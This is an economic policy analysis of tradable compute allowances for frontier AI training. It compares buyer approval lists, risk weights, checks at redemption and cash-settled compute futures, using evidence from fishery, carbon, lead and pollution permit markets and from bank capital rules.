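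Kroetz and colleagues then multiplied the price gaps by the amount of restricted quota. They estimate that the rules reduce resource rent by 25% for halibut and 9% for sablefish. Resource rent is the value of the catch minus all the costs of catching it, including a normal return on investment. Over the life of the programme, the losses total roughly $117 million for halibut and $39 million for sablefish. For halibut, the restrictions on boats and owners account for far more of the loss than the blocks do.

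The halibut estimate is uncertain because only about 1% of the sales with recorded prices involved Class A quota. The method also assumes that without the rules, all quota would be worth as much as unrestricted quota is now. If the price fell as more unrestricted quota became available, the true loss would be smaller.

*Redistribution in Environmental Permit Markets* (Aspelund, 2025), a study of Iceland's fisheries, shows why a large price gap need not mean a large loss. Iceland divides its catch between separate permit markets for small and larger boats. It also forbids firms to sell more than half of their permits in a year, to stop owners from living off permit sales while their crews stay ashore. Aspelund estimated how profitable fishing was for different boats, then simulated the market without each rule.

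Permits were on average 30% cheaper in the small-boat market, yet separating the markets reduced the gains from trade by only 5%. The limit on sales reduced them by 15%. Aspelund explains the difference with a simple formula:

gains from trade = number of permits traded × average gain per permit

Separating the boats hardly changed how many permits firms traded, because firms could still trade within their own market. It lowered the average gain by about 5%, because some permits did not reach the boats that could have used them best. The limit on sales barely changed the average gain but cut the number of permits traded by about 15%. About one firm in six ended the year just above the 50% threshold. These firms' boats caught about 10% less per day than those of other firms near the threshold, which suggests that the rule kept some relatively unproductive boats at sea.

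The price gap measures only the gain from moving the next permit to the other market. Suppose permits are worth 100 in one market and 70 in the other, and the gap would close after two permits moved. The average gain from moving them is 15, so keeping the markets separate costs only 30 in total. If 50 permits had to move before the gap closed, the separation would cost 750. In Iceland, separating the markets changed the small boats' share of the catch by only about two percentage points.

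Aspelund's percentages are shares of the gains from trade, which are only a small part of a fishery's profits, so they are not comparable with those from Alaska. In 2003 the limit on sales cost 760 million krónur, which was 16% of the gains from trade but about 2% of total profits. The simulations also hold the fleet fixed. Owners might have built larger boats in a single market, in which case separation cost more than estimated.

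Both rules served a purpose, but separating the boats served it better. For each dollar of lost profit, it created 20 times as much work for crews as the limit on sales did, because small boats need more labour for the same catch. A restriction costs less when it targets the characteristic the regulator cares about. For compute, that would favour a list of approved buyers based on evidence of safety over one based mainly on a company's age or size.

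Approving buyers of compute would resemble Iceland's separation of boats in that approved companies could still trade among themselves. If an unapproved company values a block at 100, an approved one values it at 95 and the seller values it at 40, refusing the unapproved company reduces the gain from trade from 60 to 55. If the best approved buyer values the block at 50, the gain falls to 10. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on whether the excluded companies have uses for compute that approved companies cannot match.

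### Few buyers and little time

A market for frontier compute would start with few traders. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index could form 72 buyer-seller pairs. If only the four companies with the highest grades could buy, 32 pairs would remain. Barring only trades between American and Chinese companies would leave 42, even with no review of safety practices. Cloud providers and smaller developers would add more traders, but probably not many with enough spare allowances for a large training run.

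Uncertainty does more harm when a developer needs enough allowances for such a large run. A power company that needs 1,000 carbon allowances and can get only 600 still benefits from the 600, but a developer that gets only some of the allowances for a run of fixed size may have to abandon the run. Suppose the developer must buy from five sellers, and the authority judges each sale separately with a 90% chance of approval. The chance that all five are approved is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The authority can avoid this problem by approving the buyer once for the whole amount. If it approves the amount in stages, some uncertainty returns because the developer can't be sure of getting the later allowances.

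Competitors can also infer from a large order that a training run is coming. Refineries similarly worried about revealing their production plans. A manager at one oil company told Kerr and Maré that the company did 95% of its lead trading internally because price information was so sensitive. Large technology companies could likewise move compute from their other businesses to their AI laboratories without a sale, while an independent developer would have to apply for approval and wait.

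Waiting for approval can cost far more than an audit. If a developer had chips installed but no allowances to run them, and lost $1 million for each day they sat idle, the 30 days that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed for a decision would cost it $30 million. A developer that plans ahead can apply early, so delays would do the most harm when a company needs more compute than it expected or when a seller suddenly has some to spare.

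With so few approved buyers, those on the list could also hold prices down. Suppose five companies each have one spare block, and they value their blocks at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 respectively. A single approved buyer values every block at 100 and must pay all sellers the same price. If it buys all five, it pays 90 for each and gains 50. It does best by buying three blocks at 50 each, for a gain of 150. The other two stay with companies that value them less than the buyer does, which loses 40 of a possible total gain of 250. A second approved buyer that also wanted five blocks at 100 each would push the price up until all five companies sold. A low price in a market with restricted buyers may therefore be a sign of too much buyer power rather than plentiful compute.

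Low trading volume alone would not prove that buyer approval was reducing trade. Almost anyone can open an account in the EU's carbon market, yet *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of regulated firms make no trade in a given year. The data cover every transaction from February 2005 to April 2020. Many of the firms that did not trade had received far more or far fewer free allowances than they needed that year. Others bought only in April, just before the deadline, when prices rose by more than 10% on average. Borri and colleagues estimate that buying late cost firms about €5 billion. Some companies in a compute market would probably also trade too little or too late, whatever the rules.

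### When less trading is the aim

All these losses assume that a trade which benefits both companies is worth having, which may not be true of compute. In the hypothetical auction, X, Y and Z valued the allowances at 100, 120 and 90 and would do harm of 20, 150 and 5. Suppose a careful new company, W, values them at 110 and would do harm of 5. Since a company sells only to one that values the allowances more, six sales are possible:

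| Seller and buyer | Gain to the two companies | Change in harm to others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z sells to X | 10 | +15 | −5 |
| Z sells to W | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| Z sells to Y | 30 | +145 | −115 |
| X sells to W | 10 | −15 | +25 |
| X sells to Y | 20 | +130 | −110 |
| W sells to Y | 10 | +145 | −135 |

An authority that approved only W would block four of the six sales, and the public would be better off without any of them. If it instead approved X and Y for their long records and refused W for having none, it would block the only two sales worth having. An economist who counted trades would consider both markets illiquid, but the second would allow more trades and do much more damage.

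A blocked sale also leaves the allowances with the seller, who may be more dangerous than the buyer. When X, the less careful company, sells to W, the two companies gain 10 and the harm to others falls by 15. An authority that looks only at the buyer may block such a sale and prevent both benefits.

The earlier example of 100 applicants, in which screening raised the net gain from 300 to 1,320, left out what the approved companies lose by going through approval. If fees, delays and lost trades cut the gain of each of the 81 approved safe companies from 20 to 15, they would lose 405 in total, more than twice the 180 lost by the nine safe companies that were wrongly rejected. Screening would still be worthwhile, with a net gain of 915. It would stop being worthwhile only if each approved safe company lost more than about 12.6, or nearly two-thirds of its gain. If the danger were smaller, a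 much smaller loss per company would make screening not worthwhile.

Officials may find it hard to strike this balance, because they get more blame for a harmful sale they approved than for a useful one that never happened. In 1986, the EPA began to require firms that used bubbles in areas with poor air to cut the emissions involved by 20%, but it did not require this of firms that did not use bubbles. Hahn and Hester saw a similar problem there and complained that the agency was concentrating on stopping bad bubbles and giving too little weight to the benefits of good ones.

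An authority could record how many applicants it refuses, how long decisions take and which refusals it later reverses. But it would learn much less about safe companies that never applied because they expected a refusal or could not wait for a decision.

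## Trading rules that check the holder without approving every sale

An authority that approves every purchase has to repeat much the same investigation each time a company buys. It could instead investigate less often, or at a different point, and let most sales go through without a new investigation. It could do this in at least four ways, which can be combined.

### A standing list

Under a standing list, the authority screens each company before adding it. A listed company can trade with any other listed company until the authority removes it. The registry that records who owns each allowance checks that both companies are listed, then completes the transfer. The authority repeats the screening every year or so, and sooner after an event such as a takeover.

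Suppose ten companies make a total of 60 purchases a year and each audit costs $2 million. Auditing the buyer before each purchase would cost $120 million a year, while auditing each company once would cost $20 million. A listed developer could also buy allowances the same day it needed them.

A list determines whether a company may hold compute but not how much. A company that is safe with 100 allowances may be dangerous with 1,000, and one listed company could buy all the others' allowances. The authority would therefore need to give each company a limit and have the registry block purchases above it.

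The hardest part is removing a company from the list. Suppose four listed companies share 1,000 allowances. The first allowance is worth about $100,000 to each company, and each further one is worth $200 less. They trade until each holds 250, at a price of $50,000 per allowance. The authority then discovers that one of them has been hiding security breaches and removes it from the list.

If the company must sell its 250 allowances, the other three end up with about 333 each and the price drops to about $33,000. Total compute stays the same. The removed company gets $8.3 million for allowances that were worth $12.5 million, and any allowances that a bank accepted as security for a loan lose a third of their value. The remaining companies get cheaper compute, so they have a reason to report their rivals, truthfully or not.

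If the authority cancels the 250 allowances instead, the price stays at $50,000 and total compute falls by a quarter. The removed company loses the full $12.5 million. That may be a fair penalty for hiding breaches, but it is harsh if the company was removed because the wrong investor bought it. In that case, the authority could buy the allowances back at their average price over the previous few months.

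A company that expects to be removed from the list has a reason to start its training run before the inspectors finish, and the authority can't take back a model once the company has trained it. Freezing the company's allowances before investigating would be safer, although an innocent company would lose months of computing time. The authority should leave completed sales alone. If it reversed sales by companies it later removed, every buyer would have to investigate every seller, and the list would no longer save anyone much work.

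### Risk weights

A list treats every company on it alike, whereas Christoph, in a February 2026 article, proposes requiring some companies to hold more permits than others for the same compute. The regulator identifies high-stakes training runs by the amount of compute and other signs of how capable the model will be. It caps the total compute for those runs and issues permits that companies can trade. Independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. The regulator enforces the scheme with random audits and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

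If w is a developer's risk weight and C is the compute it uses, then

allowances surrendered = w × C

A developer with a weight of 0.8 can use 1,500 units of compute with 1,200 allowances. A developer with a weight of 1.5 can use only 800. If the careful developer sells all its allowances to the careless one, total compute falls from 1,500 units to 800. The scheme therefore lets total compute vary and fixes the weighted total:

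w1 × C1 + w2 × C2 + ... = the number of allowances

If the weights are right, one allowance represents the same expected harm whoever uses it, which is the condition that makes a carbon market work. The regulator can therefore let anyone buy allowances. Resale does no damage either, because the weight applies when a developer surrenders the allowance.

Weights also reward improvement, while a list rewards it only when it takes a developer past the pass mark. A developer with a weight of 1.5 needs 1,200 allowances for a run of 800 units. If better safeguards lowered its weight to 0.8, it would need only 640. At $50,000 per allowance, it would save $28 million, so it would gain if the safeguards cost less than that.

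This works only if the weights are roughly right, and errors in them don't cancel out. Suppose two developers are equally dangerous and both deserve a weight of 1, but the evaluators give one 0.8 and the other 1.2. Compute is then cheaper for the underrated developer, so it tends to buy more. If it ends up with all 1,200 allowances, it uses 1,500 units of compute and the true risk is 25% above the cap, even though the average weight was correct.

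Developers would also try to get low weights they had not earned. Suppose a developer that deserves a weight of 1.5 conceals its failings and gets 0.8. On a run of 1,000 units, it avoids surrendering 700 allowances, worth $35 million. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $350 million to make cheating unprofitable. Christoph wants to make compliance cheaper than evasion, and with numbers like these that may take frequent audits as well as large fines.

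#### What banks did with risk weights

Christoph points to banking as a field where regulators already manage similar problems. Since an international agreement in 1988, banks have applied risk weights to their loans to work out how much capital they need. Capital is funds that can absorb losses, such as shareholders' money. The agreement required capital equal to at least 8% of an ordinary business loan, half as much for a home mortgage, and none for loans to the governments of most rich countries.

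Because all business loans had the same weight, a bank could replace a safe borrower with a riskier one that paid more interest, without needing more capital. Later rules let large banks estimate some weights with their own models, which gave them a reason to prefer models that produced low weights. In 2017 regulators agreed to limit the benefit by requiring a bank's weighted total to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

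AI developers could respond in similar ways. One might improve whatever the evaluators measure and neglect the rest. A corporate group might set up a subsidiary with excellent safeguards and a weight of 0.8, use it to train a system, and then hand the system to a careless parent company. A regulator could prevent this by giving the whole group the weight of its least careful member with access to the system. Christoph also expects some developers to split their work to keep each run below the permit threshold.

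Bank regulators can compare their weights with the records of millions of loans, some of which went bad. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an evaluator who set a weight at 0.8 when it should have been 1.5 might not discover the error in time to prevent a catastrophe.

#### Exchange ratios between places

Pollution markets have a similar problem when harm depends on location. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) explains that economists estimate a transfer coefficient for each source, which is the amount by which one ton from that source raises the concentration at a given monitoring point. If a ton from plant A raises a town's concentration by 4 units and a ton from plant B raises it by 1, the exchange ratio is 4 to 1, so A may emit one more ton only if B cuts four. By the same method, developers with weights of 1.5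 and 0.8 would exchange compute at a ratio of 1.875 to 1.

With many monitoring points, a single ratio is no longer enough, because A may be worse for one town and B for another. The exact solution is the permit in Montgomery's proof, which economists call an ambient permit. Each plant needs a separate one for every point it affects. Applied to compute, this would address the difficulty P, Q and R had in agreeing on the safest holder, since a developer would need a separate permit for the danger it posed to each state. But three states would mean three markets, each with few traders. Tietenberg notes that even for air pollution, the transactions become complicated when there are many points.

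Regulators can avoid all this by ignoring location, and they have sometimes been right to do so. In the market for lead in gasoline, for example, pipelines mixed fuel from different refineries and evened out the differences. The added cost of ignoring location varies widely. In simulations that Tietenberg collected, permits that ignored it cost only 1.07 times as much as the cheapest way of meeting a sulfate target in Los Angeles, but nearly 34 times as much for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago. Such permits become expensive when a few large sources are clustered near the dirtiest air. To clean up that area, the regulator has to make permits so scarce that distant plants also make expensive cuts, which hardly improve the air there.

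The same could happen with compute. Weights are most valuable if one careless developer in ten accounts for most of the danger, because an unweighted cap tight enough to restrain that developer would also restrict the other nine. However, weights are harder to get right for developers than for plants, because a developer's practices can change within weeks and no instrument measures the danger. A plant stays in one place, and instruments can check the estimate of its effect on the air.

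#### The buyer who can afford to be reckless

The main objection to weights is that a reckless buyer with enough money can still pay. In the market with 1,000 allowances, suppose the four companies each have a weight of 1, and a hostile government with a weight of 5 wants 100 units of compute. The government needs 500 allowances, half the total. Buying them would push the price to $75,000 and cost the government $37.5 million, which many governments could easily afford.

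The other companies now have only 500 units between them instead of 1,000, but this leaves the total expected harm unchanged only if 5 is the right weight. If 100 units are enough to train a model that can disable a neighbour's power grid, and the buyer intends to use it, the right weight might be in the thousands. A weight that high would have the same effect as a ban, and evaluators would struggle to defend any exact figure.

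A better answer is to set a minimum standard that developers must meet before the weights apply. A developer that fails it can't use any allowances, whatever it is willing to pay. The standard might require protection against theft by criminal groups, tests for dangerous abilities and an owner that isn't under sanctions. Much like a standing list, this requires a yes-or-no decision about each developer, but the authority can set a lower standard because the weights still discourage the less careful developers that meet it.

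Economists have studied when charges work better than required standards. Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues (2019), in *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities*, modelled household devices such as internet-connected cameras, which hackers have taken over to attack websites. The maker can build in security at a cost of c, and the buyer can add effort h, such as choosing a good password. The chance that hackers take over the device is

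e^−(c + k × h)

where k measures how good the buyer is at turning effort into security. A regulator can require the maker to spend c, fine buyers whose devices hackers take over, or do both. It wants as few hacked devices as possible without reducing the maker's profit too much.

With a fine of 20 and no built-in security, a skilled buyer with k of 2 exerts effort of 1.8 and has a 2.5% chance of being hacked. An unskilled buyer with k of 0.5 exerts effort of 4.6 and still has a 10% chance. Building in enough security to reach 2.5% would cost the maker 3.7 per device, which is twice what it costs the skilled buyer but half the 7.4 it would cost the unskilled one. Fines therefore suit skilled buyers, and standards suit unskilled ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that if buyers are all more effective than the maker, or all less effective, the best policy uses only fines or only standards.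 A market with both kinds of buyer may need both, although using only one is always close to the best.

For compute, the closest equivalent to the maker is the company that runs the data centre. It can install hardware that makes weights hard to copy, at lower cost than each of its customers could. Only the developer can test its own AI model or decide to delay a release. This suggests standards for the data centre and charges for the developer. AI developers differ greatly in skill, so they resemble the mixed market. The result that one tool is nearly enough is less reassuring here because it comes from a model of hacked devices, and a small increase in hacked cameras is much easier to accept than a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

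### Free ownership with checks at use

An allowance does nothing until someone uses it for a training run, so the authority could let anyone buy allowances, including banks, brokers and pension funds, and check only their use. To start a run, a developer would apply to redeem a certain number of allowances. The authority would check the developer and its plan, then cancel the allowances and issue a certificate. Data centres could not start a large job without one. The trading accounts in carbon registries already separate ownership from use to some extent.

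This makes all 90 seller-to-buyer pairings in the earlier ten-firm example possible again, and it lets banks and dealers trade too. A developer with spare allowances no longer has to find an approved company that wants them that week, because a dealer will buy them and hold them until someone does. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) makes the same argument about computing time, saying that traders who don't need the compute themselves spread risk and make it easier to buy and sell. The essay relies heavily on people at two companies that are building such a market, but its argument is standard and other commodity markets support it.

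An unapproved dealer can't redeem an allowance, so it values the allowance only for what an approved developer will eventually pay. If only two developers may redeem allowances, every price in the market depends on those two, however many banks are trading.

Checking at use also lets the authority decide when it knows most, because it can examine a particular run on a particular site and use current information about who owns the developer. The developer, though, risks being refused after paying for the allowances. It could resell them, perhaps at a loss, but it may also have hired staff and reserved chips. A preliminary ruling, valid for a few months unless the facts change, would reduce this risk.

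The greatest weakness is hoarding. Suppose a rival government buys 400 of the 1,000 allowances and never redeems them. The four companies are left with 150 each, and the price rises from $50,000 to $70,000. The purchase costs the government at most $28 million and takes away 40% of everyone else's compute for the period. Environmental groups sometimes buy carbon allowances and retire them, which makes the air a little cleaner. Some people would welcome a similar reduction in total compute, but a hoarder could instead release its allowances to a developer it favours and leave the others short. An approved developer could also hoard allowances to delay its rivals.

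The authority could cap each owner's holdings, at 5% for owners that don't run models, and require owners to disclose whom they hold allowances for. It could also keep a reserve of allowances to sell when the price rises above a set level. Allowances that expire every three months would force hoarders to keep buying new ones, but would also penalize a cautious delay like Anthropic's. The authority could extend the life of allowances for a developer that delays, but hoarders would then claim that they were also delaying out of caution.

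Unapproved owners might also have an approved developer redeem their allowances and train a model for them, so the authority has to ask the developer who will receive the model and make the developer liable for a false answer.

### Contracts settled in cash

Many people who want to trade compute care only about its price. A data centre's lenders fear that rents will fall, and a developer fears that they will rise. A futures contract lets them fix a price in advance. If the contract is settled in cash, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index, and no compute is delivered.

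CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced in May that it would offer contracts of this kind with Silicon Data, a company that publishes daily chip rental prices. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gave the terms in August. One contract tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other tracks the price of its newer B200. Each covers 730 hours of one chip, about a month's use, and traders could choose among monthly contracts up to three years ahead.

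Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s next March and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index is at $3.10 when the contracts end, the developer receives $0.60 × 730 hours × 1,000 contracts, or $438,000, which helps pay the higher rent. If the index is at $2.00, the developer pays $365,000 but spends less on rent. Either way, it still has to rent the chips from someone else.

Other exchanges have similar plans. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* describes a partnership between Ornn, which calculates an index from completed rentals, and ICE, another large exchange group. It also reports that a company called Architect bought an exchange that already had a federal licence.

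CME planned to start trading on October 5 if the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, had finished its review, but *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that approval would not come in time. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already questioned the long review while Kalshi, a prediction market, offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC extended its review of the two contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). A separate consultation on compute contracts in general drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On November 18, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were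 still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) explains some of the regulator's doubts. Companies mostly negotiate rents in private, and prices vary with the provider, the region and the type of contract. A few large providers may be able to influence the index by changing the rates they advertise. A one-cent move in the index is worth $7.30 per contract, so a provider with 100,000 contracts would make $3.65 million by moving it five cents.

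A market in compute allowances would avoid part of this problem. All allowances would be identical, even under a system of risk weights, because the weight applies only at surrender. An official registry could also record the price of every sale. Manipulation would still be possible because so few companies would be trading. In the example with 1,000 allowances, buying 400 and holding them back raised the price by $20,000. Someone who had first bought cash contracts on 10,000 allowances would gain $200 million from the increase and lose no more than $8 million on reselling the 400. Cash contracts can cover far more allowances than exist, so the authority would need to strictly limit how many contracts each trader holds. It would also have to stop its own officials from trading, since anyone who knew a company was about to come off the list could bet on the price falling.

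With those limits, cash contracts could appeal to an authority worried about hoarding. Banks and investors could bet on the price of allowances without owning any, so the authority could restrict ownership to developers and still have outsiders share the risk. This works only if the contracts settle in cash. A trader who still holds a physically settled contract when it expires must deliver or accept the goods, so the authority would again have to decide who may receive compute. The CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash, but only because delivering compute is technically awkward. Compute Desk, the company in Srinivasan's November article, is raising money partly to solve that problem.

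Cash contracts don't increase the number of trading partners for actual allowances. If only four companies may use compute, there are still only four after a thousand investors begin trading contracts on the price. A developer that needs 300 more allowances for its run may hold a contract that pays well because allowances are scarce, and still be unable to buy them.

### Choosing between the designs

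| | Harm prevented | Liquidity kept | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing list | Keeps out companies that fail screening, but treats the rest alike | High among listed companies, none for others | One full screening per company, with updates |
| Risk weights | Holds total expected harm steady if the weights are right, but needs a minimum standard to stop the worst buyers | High, as anyone may buy | An estimate of each developer's harm per unit of compute |
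| Checks at use | Stops unapproved developers from training, but not hoarding | High, with dealers and investors included | A screening of each developer and a plan for each run |
| Cash contracts | None on their own | Lets outsiders share price risk, but adds no users of compute | A reliable price index |

Risk weights have the most potential but require the most information. Stavins's 1995 article in Resources gives a reason to be wary of them. He listed pollution markets from easiest to hardest: trading in inputs (such as the lead in gasoline), emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure, and risk itself. Each is closer to the economist's ideal than the one before, but costs more to monitor and enforce. Stavins observed that governments had adopted only the first two, and thought the cost might be why.

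Compute is an input, so a plain cap on compute is at the easy end of his scale. Adding risk weights would move it straight to the hard end. His remark is more than 30 years old and concerns pollution, but the risk from an AI developer is surely harder to measure than the risk from a chimney.

An authority could start with checks at use and a minimum standard, which require it to decide only whether a developer is good enough. Limits on holdings would deal with most hoarding, and cash contracts could follow once there were enough sales to support an index. The authority might then add two or three broad classes of risk, with weights such as 1 and 2. Broad classes need less precise estimates, but a developer that fell just inside the class weighted 2 would need another 1,000 allowances for a run of 1,000 units. Those would cost $50 million at the earlier price, so the developer would fight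 the decision hard.

Before using finer weights, the authority should have two teams evaluate the same developers separately and compare their answers. If one team gave a developer a weight of 0.8 and the other gave it 1.5, 1,200 allowances would cover 1,500 units of compute under the first weight and 800 under the second.
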